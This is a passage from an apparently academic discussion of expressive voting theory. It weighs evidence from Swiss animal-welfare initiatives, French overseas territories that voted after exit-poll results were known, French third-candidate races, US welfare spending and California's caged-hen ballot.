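The ballot does not test the low-cost theory either, because a yes vote cost voters nothing whatever the probability p of being decisive, and p was the same for everyone. If anything, it shows how often people vote against a moral option that costs them nothing. In a separate survey after the vote, 51% of no voters agreed that the initiative supported the dignity of farm animals, though many of them objected to the subsidy. Mechtenberg and colleagues list six other national initiatives on animal welfare between 1989 and 2022, on subjects such as factory farming and animal testing, and Swiss voters rejected them all. The expected cost of a yes vote was low in each case because the electorate was national, so a low expected cost is not enough to produce a moral majority.

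### Voting after the result is known

Time zones once cut p to almost zero for some French citizens but not for others. Until 2005, the territories to the west of mainland France voted in presidential elections on the same Sunday as the mainland, but hours behind it. French television forecasts the result very accurately when the last mainland polls close at 8 p.m., so voters in French Polynesia knew the result by 9 a.m. local time, and those in the Caribbean and French Guiana by 2 p.m. These territories have only about 1.5% of the electorate and could rarely have changed the result. The government then moved their vote to the Saturday before.

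In *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015) compared them with the eastern territories, which voted ahead of the announcement both before and after the reform.

| Overseas territories | Turnout in 2002 | Turnout in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| West: result known in 2002 but not in 2007 | 46% | 65% |
| East: result unknown in both years | 55% | 64% |

Turnout rose by 19 points in the west and by nine in the east. Morton and colleagues estimate that knowing the result reduced turnout by about 11 percentage points, with a range of six to 18 depending on the method. They also checked parliamentary elections, in which each territory elects its own representatives and the mainland result does not decide the local race. They found no significant change there, so a general revival of interest in politics is an unlikely explanation. *Exit polls and voter turnout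 in the 2017 French elections* reports a smaller drop, of three to four points, after foreign media published exit polls before the polling stations had closed. Only people who had not yet voted could react to that news.

Tyran and Wagner call votes cast by people who knew the result "purely expressive", because those votes could not change it (p was zero). If turnout would otherwise have been 57%, about four in five of the people who would have voted still did. But some of them did not know the result, because morning voters in the Caribbean voted before the announcement, and some afternoon voters may have missed it. Others may have voted out of habit or duty, which are reasons to turn out but not to back a particular side.

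The result was also not always completely settled. In the first round in 2002, 254,000 votes separated the second and third candidates before the western territories voted, and those territories had 756,000 registered voters. In that year's second round, the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen had already lost by more than 19 million votes, but voters who thought the size of his defeat would affect later politics still had a reason to vote against him.

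Neither a selfish voter nor a simple expressive one should have stayed at home because of the news. A selfish voter already had almost nothing to gain from a one in several million chance of deciding the presidency. An expressive voter whose satisfaction does not depend on the result had the same reason to vote after the announcement as before it. The drop in turnout fits altruists, for whom even a tiny chance of deciding a national election can be worth a trip to the polls. It also fits people who overestimate their chance of deciding the result, and voters who follow the best rule for their side, since no sensible rule would have them vote once the election is decided.

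Expressive voters could have stayed at home too, if they enjoy supporting a candidate only while the contest is open, just as most football supporters stop cheering after the final whistle. But if their satisfaction disappears when p reaches zero, proponents of the expressive theory have to explain why it does not also fade as p becomes very small.

Morton and colleagues also found signs of bandwagon voting. Before the reform, a candidate with a bigger lead on the mainland tended to have a bigger lead in the western territories too. Afterwards the relation reversed, but that finding rests on only four rounds of voting, in 2007 and 2012. They cannot tell whether people switched to the winner or the winner's existing supporters were more likely to turn out. The choice between presidential candidates did not set money against morals in any obvious way, so these results don't show whether people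 vote more generously when p is zero.

### Backing a candidate who can't win

French parliamentary and local elections provide evidence about people who vote for a favourite with no chance of winning. The top two candidates in the first round qualify automatically for the second. The third qualifies only with the votes of more than 12.5% of registered citizens. In *Expressive Voting and Its Cost*, Pons and Tricaud (2018) compared races where the third candidate narrowly qualified with races where she narrowly missed. Candidates can hardly control which side of the threshold they land on, so the two sets of races should otherwise be alike.

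In a 2017 working paper on 7,257 races, Pons and Tricaud estimate that having a third candidate raised the share of registered citizens who voted for any candidate by 7.2 percentage points and lowered the other two candidates' combined share by 6.0 points. By their estimate, between 45% and 73% of the third candidate's voters would otherwise have voted for one of the other two. The rest would have stayed at home or cast a blank or spoiled ballot, much as Brennan and Hamlin expect of people who have no congenial party to support.

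The third candidate took votes mainly from the rival closest to her own views. In 19.2% of the races where she stood to the left or right of both rivals and had little chance of winning, her presence made that rival lose to the one her supporters liked least. The next table shows the votes the two rivals lost, in percentage points of registered citizens, as her prospects got worse. Her camp's strength is the total first-round vote for all candidates of her political orientation.

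| Races where the third candidate stood to one side of both rivals | Times she came first or second | Loss to the rival closer to her | Loss to the other rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| All such races | 42 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Her camp was weaker than both rivals' camps | 3 | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| Weaker than both by at least 5 points | 0 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Weaker than both by at least 10 points | 0 | 4.6 | 3.1 |

If her supporters had cared only about who won, more of them should have deserted her in the hopeless races. But the closer rival lost about as many votes there as in other races. Random voting can't explain this, since it would have hurt both rivals equally. The rivals also didn't change their campaign spending when she ran.

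A mild loyalty is enough to explain why so many people stayed with their favourite candidate. About 25,000 people voted for a candidate in the average second round. If every vote share from 45% to 55% is equally likely for the two leading candidates, the chance that one vote decides the result is about 1 in 2,500. Someone who would gain $1,000 from her second choice's victory then gives up an expected 40 cents by voting for her favourite. If 60,000 other people would also gain $1,000 each, an altruist who gives their gains a weight of 0.001 gives up an expected $24 on their account. So these voters were probably not altruists of that kind, unless they thought their second choice would do other people little good.

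Voters may also stay loyal for reasons other than enjoying the vote. A supporter may want her party to look strong before the next election, or she may have misjudged what others would do. Pons and Tricaud build a model in which some voters always back their favourite, and others follow a rule that sends some of them to their second choice. Among the rule followers, the naive ones overlook the people who will never switch, so too few of them desert the favourite to save their second choice. The vote counts alone can't separate the naive voters from the expressive ones, so Pons and Tricaud have to use their model to estimate how many there are of each.

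About half of the third candidates who qualify withdraw, often because of an alliance between parties. Those who stay may have supporters who are especially unwilling to compromise. If so, 19.2% overstates how often a third candidate would change the winner if nobody withdrew. Few of these votes were moral in Tullock's sense, and in 37% of districts the third candidate came from the far right. The votes show people ending up worse off as a group because they voted for the side they like.

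### Welfare spending and caged eggs

Sobel and Wagner (2004), in *Expressive Voting and Government Redistribution*, tested Tullock's idea about help for the poor on welfare spending by US states. If voting for generosity has a lower expected cost when a vote is less likely to be decisive, governments should pay out more welfare where decisive votes are less likely, and they found that pattern.

Altruism predicts much of this pattern too. One vote is less likely to decide an election in a state with more voters, but such a state also has more poor people, so an altruist can help more people by voting for welfare. States with large populations also differ in their cities, incomes and politics, which may affect welfare spending. Voters also choose politicians, not welfare budgets. A close race makes each vote more likely to be decisive, but it also changes what politicians promise and to whom,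 so spending could vary with that probability even if no voter ever considered it.

Egg purchases and votes allow a more direct version of Tullock's comparison. In 2008, about 63% of California's voters backed Proposition 2, which required that hens have room to turn around and spread their wings. At the time, most American shoppers were buying eggs from caged hens. Agricultural economists call this difference the vote-buy gap. It resembles the behavior of Tullock's man, who refuses the charity's request but votes for the tax.

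However, as with Tullock's tax, the gap could exist even if every vote were sure to count. Suppose eggs from one uncaged hen would cost a household $20 more a year, and the household values her comfort at $5. It buys the cheaper eggs. A ban would cost the household the same $20 but free millions of hens, so it would vote for the ban even if its vote alone decided the outcome. A shopper may also be willing to pay her share only if everyone else has to, which a law can guarantee but a purchase can't.

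Ignorance and habit could also explain why people vote to ban cages but buy eggs from caged hens. A shopper may first learn how hens live during the campaign, and may still buy her usual eggs afterwards. Voters may not realise how much a ban would raise the price. The people who vote for a ban may also not be the ones who buy most of the eggs, and someone who rarely eats eggs would lose almost nothing from it. Matching each person's vote with her shopping would rule out only this last explanation. To isolate the effect of a vote's small chance of deciding the outcome, one would have to vary that chance, p, for the same people and the same ban.

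### Why elections can't vary p cleanly

Real electorates differ greatly in size, so p does too, but mostly in a range where the low-cost theory predicts no effect. Suppose a measure would leave each voter $100 worse off and, as before, every yes share from 45% to 55% is equally likely.

| Number of voters | Chance that one vote decides | Expected price of a yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | $1 |
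| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10¢ |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1¢ |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.001¢ |

A voter with a d of 50 cents changes sides when the electorate reaches about 2,000. As the electorate grows from one million to 100 million, the price of a vote falls a hundredfold, but only voters with a d below a tenth of a cent would change sides. The theory therefore predicts hardly any difference between large American states. The price of a vote could explain Sobel and Wagner's result only if voters greatly overestimated p or had much more than $100 at stake.

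What voters can expect to lose materially by voting on moral grounds depends on their chance of casting the deciding vote, which changes enough to matter only in villages and small towns. But, as in the laboratory committees, a larger electorate also changes what a measure costs or achieves, which can sway an altruist. People in a village are also more likely to ask one another how they voted.

Comparing close races with lopsided ones in places of the same size doesn't isolate the effect of p, the chance that one vote decides the outcome. Opinion is more evenly divided in close races, which also bring more campaigning, news coverage and arguments. The votes also determine p, so a researcher who finds low p and many moral votes in the same place can't tell which caused the other.

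Neither researchers nor voters know p, the probability that one vote decides the outcome. Tyran and Wagner mention the 2016 British referendum on leaving the European Union, after which some people who had voted to leave out of patriotism or protest said they regretted it. They had not expected their side to win. This sounds like expressive voting by people who misjudged the risk, but no single vote decided the referendum. Someone who regretted her own ballot, and not just the result, may have blamed herself for what people like her had done together, which is closer to the reasoning of a voter who imagines others copying her. Or she may have learned more about the consequences.

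Official counts also never show whether anybody voted for something she would have rejected if the decision had been hers alone. Even the Texas liquor referendums, which put the same question to voters in hundreds of places, show only who turned out and which side won.

Comparing votes held under different voting rules may be more informative than comparing electorates of different sizes, as it was for Ginzburg and colleagues in the laboratory. Florida has required 60% for amendments to its constitution since 2006, while most American states require a simple majority. A fair comparison would still need two states with similar voters and nearly identical measures, and Florida's higher threshold gives campaigners there a strong reason to write milder proposals.
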